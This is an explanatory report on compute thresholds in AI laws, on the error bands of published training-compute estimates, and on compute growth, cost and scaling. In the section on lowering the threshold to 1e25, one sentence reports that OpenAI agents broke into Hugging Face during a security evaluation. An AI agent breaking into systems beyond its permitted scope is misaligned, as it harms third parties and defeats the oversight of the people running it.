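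SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Unlike the EU's recital, SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so M's developer could argue for a total of 9.1e25 and stay below the threshold. The law counts integer and floating-point operations alike, regardless of precision, so a developer that switches to an 8-bit format reaches the threshold after less chip time. The most extensive duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to these definitions by January 1, 2027, and annually after that.

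New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. The version the legislature passed in 2025 combined a threshold of 1e26 operations with a minimum compute cost of $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments, which brought its definitions close to California's. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, required developers to report models trained with more than 1e26 operations.

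| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Index, GPT-4 = 0 | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1e25 | −0.32 | Any |
| California's SB 53 | 1e26 | +0.68 | Fullest duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1e26 | +0.68 | Above $500 million in revenue |

GPT-4 falls between the two thresholds. The index values are approximate for legal purposes, because a total under EU rules can include a teacher model's compute and the estimate for GPT-4 does not.

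### How many models one order of magnitude adds

In mid-2025, a threshold of 1e25 FLOP would have covered dozens of models, instead of the handful above 1e26. Epoch AI listed 33 models above 1e25 and named another 22 that it thought were probably below but could not rule out. Of the listed models with a compute figure, only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 1e26, and the figure for Opus 4 was speculative.

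The ratio shrinks as the leading developers move further past both thresholds. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 165 models above 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 percent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 1e26 (45 to 148). The lower threshold would then cover about twice as many models as the higher one, down from more than ten times as many, but there would still be 84 extra models to oversee.

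Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives broadly similar numbers for the higher threshold. It projects the size of the largest run from spending, chip prices and training time, then distributes compute across the other models in the pattern seen since 2010. The median projection rises from about 30 notable models above 1e26 at the start of 2027 to 235 by 2030. A conservative scenario gives 10 and 61, and an aggressive one gives 80 and 528. These counts treat DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because they share a pretraining run, so a law that counted each variant separately would cover more models.

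Both forecasts date from spring 2025, and their figures for 1e26 now look high. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, which would have made it about 11 times larger in the 19 months after Grok 3. The highest public estimate only doubled in that time, and secret runs probably don't account for the whole shortfall. The figures for 1e25 are less sensitive to the size of the largest run, because a developer can pass that threshold with a much smaller one.

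### The case for lowering the threshold to 1e25

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but described its 1e26 threshold as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 1e25. On December 4, according to IT之家, Sam McCandlish argued that a threshold of 1e26 alone can miss capable models, including some of Anthropic's own. McCandlish also blamed reliance on that threshold for the rules not covering a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

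According to backslashN, the totals behind McCandlish's argument include reinforcement learning and other post-training. It is less clear whether they include teacher models. In the same thread, Nesov considered it possible that Anthropic had distilled Claude Opus 4.8 partly from a larger model, Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8's total under the EU's rule could be well above the compute used for its own training. A threshold of 1e26 might therefore miss some models because of the counting rule, and including teacher models' compute would catch them without lowering the threshold.

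In a policy framework written mainly for the US federal government, Anthropic (2026) proposes rules that would cover only developers that train models with more than 1e25 FLOP and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

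David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to President Trump, objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller companies and favor rich ones, which can absorb the costs more easily. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his November 30 remark that 1e25 FLOP is about one hundredth of the 1e27 FLOP used to train leading models. In October, he had warned that a draft bill from Anthropic would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

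The factor of 100 is about right for the largest run on record, estimated at 9.4e26 FLOP. But if some frontier models took less than 1e26, they are less than one order of magnitude above the proposed threshold. The worry about startups depends on the company-size test. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, 1e25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which many startups could afford, but few of them earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion on research. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, describing the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If a final law dropped the size test, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

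A fixed threshold also covers smaller developers each year as chips get cheaper. Heim and Koessler treat this as a reason to raise the threshold, along with any evidence that the models just above it pose little risk. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can then reach a given capability with less compute. McCandlish's disclosure strengthens the case for lowering the threshold without weakening the case for raising it, and Anthropic's size test is an attempt to address both.

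McCandlish acknowledged that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Several capable open-weight models would still fall below the lower threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took 9.7e24 FLOP by the 6ND formula, and post-training that used a little over 3 percent as much compute would bring the total above 1e25.

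## How errors in published figures carry into the index

The legal thresholds of 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP are one order of magnitude apart, and many published estimates of training compute are less precise than that. A reader needs to know both the score and its error to say that one model took more compute than another, or that it crossed a threshold.

### Epoch AI's confidence bands

Each of Epoch AI's three confidence labels has a factor that defines a 90 percent confidence interval. If the labels are accurate, the true value falls within that interval for nine records in ten.

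| Label | Factor in either direction | Band on the index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | ±0.5 | 0.30 |
| Likely | 10 | ±1.0 | 0.61 |
| Speculative | 31 | ±1.5 | 0.91 |

The last column assumes that errors on the index follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. About 90 percent of values then fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the center, so dividing half the width of the band by 1.645 gives the standard deviation. About a third of errors are larger than one standard deviation, so a Speculative estimate has roughly a one in three chance of being wrong by more than a factor of 8.

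A label applies to the whole record, which can include parameters and dataset size as well as training compute, and it reflects the least certain of them. A well-documented compute figure can therefore get a poor label when the parameter count is unknown. The Confident label covers totals that developers published as well as totals for which Epoch AI had to guess the utilization. Meta published the total for Llama 3.1 405B along with the inputs, so the model's compute is known far more precisely than to a factor of 3. The bands are best treated as defaults, to be replaced when the notes on a record support a narrower one.

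### Why the bands are symmetric

Errors in the inputs to an estimate multiply, so they add on the logarithmic index. Assuming twice as many chips as the developer used makes a score 0.30 too high, and assuming half as many makes it 0.30 too low. The error band is therefore symmetric if the two mistakes are equally likely. The sum of several independent errors also tends toward a bell curve, even if the individual errors don't follow one.

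Independent errors partly offset one another. Suppose an analyst's 90 percent bands are ±0.10 for the number of chips, ±0.11 for utilization, ±0.10 for duration and ±0.12 for the number format. Adding them gives ±0.43, a factor of 2.7, but the total would be that far off only if all four inputs were wrong by the full amount in the same direction. The usual method is to square the four numbers, add the squares and take the square root, which gives ±0.22, a factor of 1.6.

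A symmetric band doesn't work when one end of it is physically implausible. Epoch AI estimates Claude Opus 4's training compute at 1.5e26 FLOP and labels the figure Speculative. A factor of 31 above that is 4.7e27 FLOP, which would have taken 100,000 H100s more than three and a half years at 40 percent utilization. Epoch AI's notes on the model give a much narrower range of 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP, which extends 0.48 orders of magnitude below the central figure and 0.12 above it.

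### The gap between two models

Let e_A and e_B be the errors in the scores of models A and B. The error in the gap between them is e_A − e_B, and its square is

e_A² − 2e_A e_B + e_B².

If the two errors are independent and neither tends to be positive or negative, the middle term averages out to zero. The standard deviation of the gap is then

σ_gap = √(σ_A² + σ_B²).

Statisticians call this adding in quadrature. The same rule works for the 90 percent bands, because each is the same multiple of its standard deviation. Comparing a Speculative model with a Confident one gives a band of √(1.5² + 0.5²) = 1.58, or about 1.6 orders of magnitude. Most of that comes from the Speculative estimate, so even knowing the reference run's compute exactly would only reduce the band to 1.5.

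| Labels of the two models | Band on the gap | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and Confident | ±0.71 | 5 |
| Confident and Likely | ±1.12 | 13 |
| Likely and Likely | ±1.41 | 26 |
| Confident and Speculative | ±1.58 | 38 |
| Likely and Speculative | ±1.80 | 63 |
| Speculative and Speculative | ±2.12 | 132 |

Few comparisons between recent leading models pass this test. Two Likely estimates have to differ by a factor of 26 before the band on their gap excludes zero, and most of the leading models of 2024 and early 2025 are within a factor of 10 of one another. GPT-4's lead of 1.83 over GPT-3 does pass, even if GPT-4's figure is Speculative.

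### Errors in the reference run

An error in the reference run's compute figure shifts every other score by the same amount, just as switching to a different reference run would, and leaves the gaps between those scores unchanged. If GPT-4 took 4.2e25 FLOP, twice the current estimate, then Grok 3 is 1.04 above it instead of 1.34, and Llama 3.1 405B is 0.04 below it instead of 0.26 above.

A chart should therefore show only each model's own error on its bar, with GPT-4's error as a separate bar on the zero line. Adding GPT-4's error to every model's bar would make the bars for Grok 3 and Llama overlap heavily, even though that error has no bearing on which of them took more compute.

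The length of that separate error bar depends on which of Epoch AI's two labels for GPT-4 is used. The documentation labels the estimate "Speculative", which gives ±1.5. The mid-2025 list of large models labels it "Low-precision", which is one step better than "Speculative" on that list's own scale. If "Low-precision" corresponds to "Likely", the bar is ±1.0.

The difference matters for Grok 3, whose figure the list labels "High-precision". If we treat that label as equivalent to "Confident", Grok 3's lead over GPT-4 is 1.34 ± 1.58 in the first case and 1.34 ± 1.12 in the second. Only the second range rules out the possibility that Grok 3 used less compute than GPT-4. The second reading is better, given the leaked details of GPT-4.

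### Ranking Claude Opus 4

Epoch AI's central estimate of 1.5e26 FLOP gives Claude Opus 4 a score of +0.85. GPT-4.5, at 6.4e25 FLOP, scores +0.48. Opus 4 therefore seems to have taken 2.3 times as much compute to train as GPT-4.5, a gap of 0.37 on the index.

The figure for GPT-4.5 comes from benchmark scores, a method with an average error of a factor of 2.2 in Epoch AI's tests. For a bell curve, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.43. With the Speculative label's 0.91 for Opus 4, the standard deviation of the gap is

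√(0.91² + 0.43²) = 1.01.

The gap is only 0.37 standard deviations, so the chance that Opus 4 took more compute than GPT-4.5 is about 64 percent.

An analyst could instead take the range for Opus 4 in Epoch AI's notes, 5e25 to 2e26, as the 90 percent interval. The geometric midpoint of that range is 1e26, a third lower than Epoch AI's central figure, and the standard deviation is 0.18 orders of magnitude. The gap between Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 then shrinks to 0.19 orders of magnitude and the standard deviation of the gap to 0.47, which makes the chance 66 percent. The narrower range hardly changes the odds because it also brings the best guess for Opus 4 closer to GPT-4.5.

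The choice of range matters much more in a comparison with Grok 3, at 4.6e26 FLOP. The chance that Grok 3 took more compute than Opus 4 is 69 percent with the Speculative band and 97 percent with the narrower range. Both calculations treat Grok 3's figure as Confident and the errors as independent. Independence is doubtful because Epoch AI based its view of Opus 4 partly on the idea that the model might be on a similar scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

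### How many decimal places to publish

A step of 0.01 on the index is a 2.3 percent difference in compute, and outsiders don't know any closed model's total that precisely. A step of 0.1 is a 26 percent difference. One decimal place is reasonable for a model whose parameter and token counts are public. A second is justified only when comparing operation counts that follow exactly the same rule, because leaving out attention alone can change the second decimal.

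For a closed model, a range is more informative than another digit. "About +0.9, probably between +0.4 and +1.0" is a fair summary of Epoch AI's view of Opus 4 in 2025, while "+0.85" on its own implies far too much precision. Writing the estimate in FLOP has the same problem, since "1.5e26" also looks accurate to two digits. Two decimals are still useful in intermediate steps, to keep rounding errors from building up and to let readers check the calculation.

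### Anthropic's disclosure of December 4, 2026

All of these calculations assume that an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check this for its own models on December 4, 2026, when McCandlish stated that most of that year's Claude models had taken less than 1e26 FLOP and that outsiders had generally guessed too high. The statement accompanied an article by Kaplan, which was mainly about pretraining loss but gave the same upper limit. Some of the models below that limit advanced the frontier. As backslashN noted, the totals include post-training, so pretraining alone took even less.

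Like McCandlish, Kaplan credited better algorithms. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese AI publication 机器之心, also describes Kaplan's prediction that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 1e26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Much of that compute is not counted in the total for a single model.

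The disclosure covers only "most" models, and Anthropic did not say which were the exceptions or give a figure for any model. If each release counts once, a small model such as Haiku 5.5 counts as much as Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest release. In the thread under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having taken more than 1e26 FLOP. Nesov thinks the models below 1e26 FLOP probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0.

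The disclosure also cannot show whether estimates for other companies are too high. IT之家 reports that Anthropic cannot see other developers' figures. If Anthropic is right that it trains more efficiently than they do, a correction that suits Claude would be too large for Grok or GPT. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the same threshold and also gives no totals for individual models.

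The disclosure also doesn't directly test Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4, a model released in 2025. If later Opus 4 models share its pretraining run and took less than 1e26 FLOP, the central figure of 1.5e26 was too high, but the range of 5e25 to 2e26 would still be correct.

Even without an exact figure, an upper limit can substantially lower a best guess. Suppose an analyst had put an invented 2026 model at 1.5e26 FLOP with a Likely band, then learned that the true total was below 1e26. The total could be anywhere below that limit, so the new estimate should not be just under it. Keeping only the part of the bell curve below 1e26 and taking its median gives a new best guess of about 4.5e25. This is 70 percent below the old estimate, although the limit is only a third below it.

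### Nesov's revised estimate

After the disclosure, Nesov cut the estimate for the Opus 4 models to about a quarter of the original. The table lists the assumptions behind both versions. The last column shows a simpler revision that Nesov considered first, which keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters and halves the model's size.

| Assumption | Original | Revised | Halving the size only |
|---|---|---|---|
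| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion | 325 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| Utilization when serving customers | 0.6 to 0.7 | about 0.4 | about 0.3 |
| Number format in pretraining | 8-bit | 16-bit | not specified |
| Hardware, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 | not specified |
| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 3.0e26 | 7.3e25 | 7.6e25 |

Going from 650 to 450 billion parameters lowers the index by 0.32, because the parameter count is squared in the formula. Halving the tokens per parameter lowers it by another 0.30.

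The revised hardware assumptions also cut the total by a factor of 4, because half as many chips perform half as many operations in the same time, and H100s run at half the speed in a 16-bit format. At 40 percent utilization, the original run would have taken 88 days and the revised one 84. The design and hardware changes are two descriptions of one correction, so multiplying them would wrongly cut the estimate by a factor of 16.

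Nesov originally made the reasonable assumption that training would move to an 8-bit format, because Nvidia designed its Rubin chips to be especially fast in one.

The utilization in the table is for chips serving customers, and Nesov lowered it to keep the smaller model consistent with Anthropic's prices. The cost of generating a token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters divided by the utilization. That ratio is about 1,000 billion for the original estimate, 1,125 billion for the revised one and 1,083 billion for the simpler alternative, so all three fit the prices about equally well. An analyst who overestimates utilization will therefore overestimate the model's size, and will overestimate training compute by even more because the calculation squares the size.

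It isn't certain which of these assumptions were wrong. Nesov had at least four to adjust, and several combinations would bring the estimate under the one upper limit Anthropic supplied. The revised figure of 7.3e25 FLOP is plausible, and it puts Opus 4 only 0.06 above GPT-4.5 on the index, effectively a tie.

### Errors that estimators share

The error in an estimate is the sum of a bias, b, which is the same for every estimate in a group, and a random part, u, which differs from one estimate to the next. Averaging many estimates shrinks the random part, because values that are too high offset values that are too low, but it leaves the bias unchanged. For example, if every analyst assumes an 8-bit format and the developer used a 16-bit one, averaging a hundred estimates won't remove the error caused by that assumption.

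In practice, errors are often partly shared. If n estimates each have standard deviation σ and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If ten Likely estimates of the same model, each with σ = 0.61, have independent errors, their average has a standard deviation of 0.19. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.45, and adding more estimates could not bring it below 0.43. An analyst who assumed these correlated errors were independent would think the average more than twice as precise as it is.

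Estimates of closed models' training compute can share an upward bias. Estimators often assume that a company with a lot of chips used many of them for its best model. Epoch AI cites the developer's available hardware as part of its case for placing o1, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 1e25 FLOP. That reasoning is sound for a low threshold but riskier for choosing a central estimate, because the company may have spent most of its chip time on experiments or on serving customers. Estimates from benchmark scores also tend to be too high, because better training methods raise scores just as more compute does.

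Epoch AI's published tests of the benchmark method provide weak evidence of such a bias. Five of the seven listed estimates were too high, and their average error was +0.16 on the index. But if high and low errors were equally likely, at least five of seven estimates would be too high about 23 percent of the time, and two of the seven results are for the same Llama model. Anthropic's statement is stronger evidence, though only for Claude.

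One wrong assumption can also affect estimates for more than one model. When Nesov revised the estimate for Opus 4, the forecast for a 2027 frontier model fell by a factor of 4 as well, because both had assumed 8-bit training at large scale. An outsider who had treated the two original figures as separate evidence that Anthropic's runs were very large would have counted the same assumption twice.

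Confidence bands drawn for one model at a time can hide an error shared by many estimates. If ten Speculative estimates are all three times too high, every true value is still inside its band, and no single record looks wrong. But if the errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, the chance that all ten were too high would be 1 in 1,024.

A bias cancels out of the gap between two models only if it affects both figures by the same factor. Epoch AI's figures for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 are 1.5e26 and 5.0e25 FLOP, a gap of 0.48. If both are three times too high, that gap is still right. Correcting them would, however, reduce the gap between Opus 4 and Llama 3.1 405B from 0.60 to 0.12, because Llama's figure was published by Meta and doesn't share the bias. Such a bias therefore most affects comparisons between a closed model and a documented one.

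A bias that grows over time also distorts trends. If estimates for 2023 were accurate on average and those for 2026 were four times the true values, measured growth would exceed real growth by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year.

An estimate based on different evidence is more useful than another estimate of the same kind. Nesov's *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, which set out the earlier forecasts, implies about 2e26 FLOP for GPT-4o, based on the compute available at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's estimate from benchmark scores is 3.8e25, about a fifth as much. Averaging the two would hide the disagreement. Finding out how much of its hardware OpenAI devoted to that run could show which figure is wrong and whether other estimates based on available hardware have the same problem.

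## An order of magnitude in time, hardware and money

A trend fitted to dozens of models depends less on any one estimate than a comparison of two models does, though a bias shared by the estimates can still skew it. The trend also shows roughly how long developers have taken to make their largest training runs ten times larger.

### Fitting a growth rate

The analyst first selects the frontier models, for example those in the top ten by training compute when they came out. A regression of the logarithm of their compute on release date then gives the line

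log₁₀ C = a + st,

where t is the date in years and s is the slope in orders of magnitude a year. Compute grows by a factor of 10^s a year, and one order of magnitude takes 1/s years. At the 4.2 times a year that Epoch AI found for the frontier after 2018, s is 0.62 and an order of magnitude takes about 1.6 years. The 90 percent interval for the growth rate, 3.6 to 4.9, makes that 1.4 to 1.8 years.

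| Published | Models | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Largest runs since 2012 | 11.5 times | 1.06 | 0.9 |
| 2022 | Notable models, 2010 to 2022 | 4 times | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 2024 | Top ten, after 2018 | 4.2 times | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| November 2026 | Top five language models since 2020 | 5 times | 0.70 | 1.4 |

The first row comes from OpenAI, which reported a doubling time of 3.4 months. Its data ran up to AlphaGo Zero, one of the two outliers that Epoch AI excludes. Ending on such an outlier makes the trend steeper, which probably explains part of the drop between the first two rows.

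The other three rows come from Epoch AI. The latest estimate has a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times a year, which includes the 2024 figure, so the last two rows don't show that growth sped up. Estimates over short periods are much less precise. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4 times a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. An order of magnitude would take eleven months at the fastest of those rates and nearly six years at the slowest.

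These rates describe past growth, and the regression gives no reason to expect them to continue. Training compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between mid-2017 and May 2024, largely because these models started with less compute than the rest of the field and caught up around 2020. Extending that rate from GPT-3 would have put the largest run at about 9e26 FLOP by December 2023, but Gemini Ultra, released that month, used about 5e25 FLOP.

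Epoch AI tentatively attributes the slowdown around 2018 to hardware limits. Early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale up quickly, but runs beyond about 1e22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. If that is right, the growth rate depends on how hard it is to get more hardware and could change again.

### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

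Epoch AI also fitted separate trends to chip speed, number of chips and training time for frontier models since 2018. At these rates, the product of the three would grow tenfold in 1.8 years, and the last column below shows how much each would grow in that time.

| Factor | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 0.15 | 1.84 times |
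| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 0.23 | 2.54 times |
| Training time | 1.53 times | 0.18 | 2.13 times |
| Product | 3.65 times | 0.56 | 10 times |

The product is lower than the 4.17 times a year that Epoch AI measured for training compute directly, because Epoch AI fitted the three lines to different sets of models. The sets differ because a developer may name its chips without saying how many it used or how long the run lasted. When Epoch AI multiplied the three numbers for each model that had all of them and fitted one line to the results, growth was 4.27 times a year, which was not statistically different from the direct measurement. Utilization may also have risen, by about 1.1 times a year, but only 22 models had utilization data.

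Individual steps can have a very different mix. Take the leaked figures for GPT-4, with 25,000 A100s running for 95 days at 34 percent utilization. Suppose that xAI trained Grok 3 on 100,000 H100s in a 16-bit format at 40 percent utilization, which would have taken 133 days. The increase in chip speed, number of chips, training time and utilization is then

3.2 × 4 × 1.4 × 1.18 = 21.

Longer training accounts for only 11 percent of that step on the logarithmic scale, compared with a third in the general trend.

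### Why runs can't keep getting longer

A developer that wants a model by a certain date has to decide when to start training. Starting earlier gives more chip time, but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of a run of length L is proportional to

L × e^(−gL),

which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35 times a year and algorithms 3 times a year. That makes g = ln(1.35 × 3) = 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's own central estimate is also 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2.

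Training time for the top five language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Grok 3's hypothetical 133-day run could roughly double in length before reaching the limit, which would add only 0.29 to the index.

If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, and an order of magnitude would take 1.8 years instead of 1.4. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster. Epoch AI also thinks they can add new chips partway through a run, which would make the limit less strict than the formula suggests. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic keep pretraining existing models, and if they can adopt better methods as they go, they have less reason to stop at nine months.

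### The price of ten times more compute

At any given time, ten times as much compute costs about ten times as much money. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, a run of 1e26 FLOP costs about $140 million and one of 1e27 about $1.4 billion. Waiting makes the increase cheaper. Cottier and colleagues found that the hardware and energy cost of frontier training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, or 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. Cost therefore rose only about fourfold in the 1.6 years that compute took to grow tenfold.

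Most of the saving came from faster chips. Multiplying the growth in the number of chips by the growth in training time shows that chip-hours grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, close to the growth in cost. Developers were therefore paying roughly the same for a chip-hour, but each chip did about 40 percent more work than a year earlier.

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The trend held reasonably well for at least the first two years. Based on the leaked figures, renting the chips for GPT-4's final run would have cost about $63 million. Cottier and colleagues found that rental costs grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, which would bring the cost to about $530 million by July 2025, when Grok 4 came out. Grok 4's estimated 246 million H100-hours would cost $490 million at $2 each.

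More recent figures suggest faster growth in cost. Epoch AI now estimates that cost grows 3.5 times a year and compute 5 times. At those rates, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply cost by about six. Compute per dollar would grow 1.43 times a year, close to the 1.49 times that Epoch AI reports for chip performance per dollar since 2023. But chip performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In 2026, the hourly price of renting chips had risen about 30 percent by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

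Company budgets are a poor guide to the cost of a single run. Josh You (2026) reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the rates above, a run of 1e26 FLOP would cost less than 1.5 percent of that quarter's spending, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than such a run. The rest of the spending goes to serving customers, experiments and other work.

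### Why the record has grown more slowly than the hardware

The largest known data center, Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If all of it ran at 40 percent utilization in a 16-bit format, it could perform 1e27 operations in 19 days and 1e28 in a little over six months. *AI scaling*, an Epoch AI overview, reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which works out to an order of magnitude every 1.9 years. The highest estimate for a training run has risen much more slowly since Grok 3, by about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year.

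The difference is partly a matter of choice. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by Transformer, quotes estimates from You that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000, probably more. In You's view, using half the company's chips on one run for three months would be "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed them for customers and experiments. Reinforcement learning also offered similar gains for much less compute at the time, and You expected no pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027.

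Over a longer period, developers could run short of chips to buy or rent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A company's compute can grow faster than the world's only if the company takes a larger share of the chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the world's compute and grew fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled each year, they would have about 80 percent within five years. Their growth would then have to slow toward the world's rate, at which an order of magnitude takes 2.1 years. To keep growing fourfold, they would need global spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion.

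### Which models go into the trend

Poleg's chart uses a running maximum, so only record-breaking runs affect it. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the record rose by 3.48 orders of magnitude, or 0.55 a year. The fit to the top five language models gives 0.70 a year over nearly the same period. The 0.55 figure depends entirely on the first and last runs, and starting from a run as unusually large as GPT-3 lowers it. A running maximum also can't fall, so it wouldn't show a decline if every new model used less compute than the last record.

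Using more models makes the trend steadier, but the exact number seems to matter little, since Epoch AI found no significant difference in growth between the top 5, 10 and 15. Missing models are a bigger problem. If the largest closed models have no compute estimate, smaller models with published figures take their places in the top ten, which lowers the recent end of the trend line. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

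Compute values imputed from benchmark scores can fill some of the gaps. This regression compares compute with dates rather than with benchmark scores, so including them doesn't make it circular. Epoch AI added 11 imputed values to a January 2025 analysis, including figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the results hardly changed. But if better training methods make the newest imputed values too high, the fitted slope will be too steep.

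A simple case shows by how much. Suppose the models in a fit are spread evenly over T years, and the estimates in the last fraction f of that time are all too high by d orders of magnitude. The fitted slope is then too high by

6df(1 − f) ÷ T.

If a seven-year fit has a slope of 0.70 but every estimate in the last year is four times too high, the size of Nesov's correction for Opus 4, then d is 0.60 and the true slope is about 0.64, or growth of 4.3 times a year. If the estimates for the last two years are all four times too high, the true slope is about 0.60, or 3.9 times a year. An order of magnitude would then have taken 1.6 or 1.7 years, respectively, instead of 1.4.

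The real correction is probably smaller, since Anthropic's disclosure covers only its own models and some of those may have no estimate in the fit. Lower figures could also cause another model to replace one in the top five.

### The gap between Chinese and other developers

Epoch AI used data up to January 2025 to compare the top ten language and multimodal models from China with the top ten from elsewhere. Training compute had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year in China since late 2021 and by a factor of 4.8 a year elsewhere. At its own growth rate, the Chinese trend would take about two years to reach the level already reached elsewhere.

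China's growth rate of 2.9 times a year is 0.46 orders of magnitude, so two years of growth covers a gap of 0.92 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 8. Other developers were growing by 0.68 orders of magnitude a year and had passed China's level only about 1.4 years earlier. China was therefore two years behind if the lag is the time it would need to reach the level the others had already reached, but 16 months behind if it is the time since they were at China's level, an ambiguity that giving the gap in orders of magnitude avoids.

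The estimated gap also depends on the choice of fit. If Epoch AI had chosen only by a standard statistical score that weighs fit against complexity, its estimates would have been 3.5 times a year for Chinese growth and 1.5 years for the catch-up time, which gives a gap of 0.82 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI may also have missed more Chinese models than others, despite a deliberate effort to find them.

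If the original rates had continued, the gap would have widened by 0.22 orders of magnitude a year, to about 1.3 in December 2026. Comparing individual models gives a wider range of gaps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining run is 2.0 orders of magnitude below the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, but only about 1.0 below a Claude model that took just under 1e26 FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may not be the largest Chinese run. Kimi K3 would be 1.65 orders of magnitude below the GPT-6 Astra estimate if Moonshot AI pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens.

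The hardware gap is of a similar size. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's flagship AI site has roughly 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, a gap of 1.15 orders of magnitude. They expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia, a gap of 1.40 orders of magnitude. Chinese developers don't depend on Huawei alone, though, and DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia's H800s.

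## Scaling experiments on what ten times more compute buys

The benefit of ten times more compute is harder to measure than its cost. Comparing released models doesn't isolate that benefit, because developers change their data and methods along with their compute budgets. Scaling experiments avoid this problem because one developer trains many models by the same recipe and changes only the scale.

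### The power law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. (Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the work, are the same people who made Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026.) Over about eight orders of magnitude of compute, the loss followed a straight line on logarithmic axes. For models of the best size for their budget, the formula is

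L = (C_c ÷ C)^0.050,

where C_c is a constant, about 2.7e28 FLOP.

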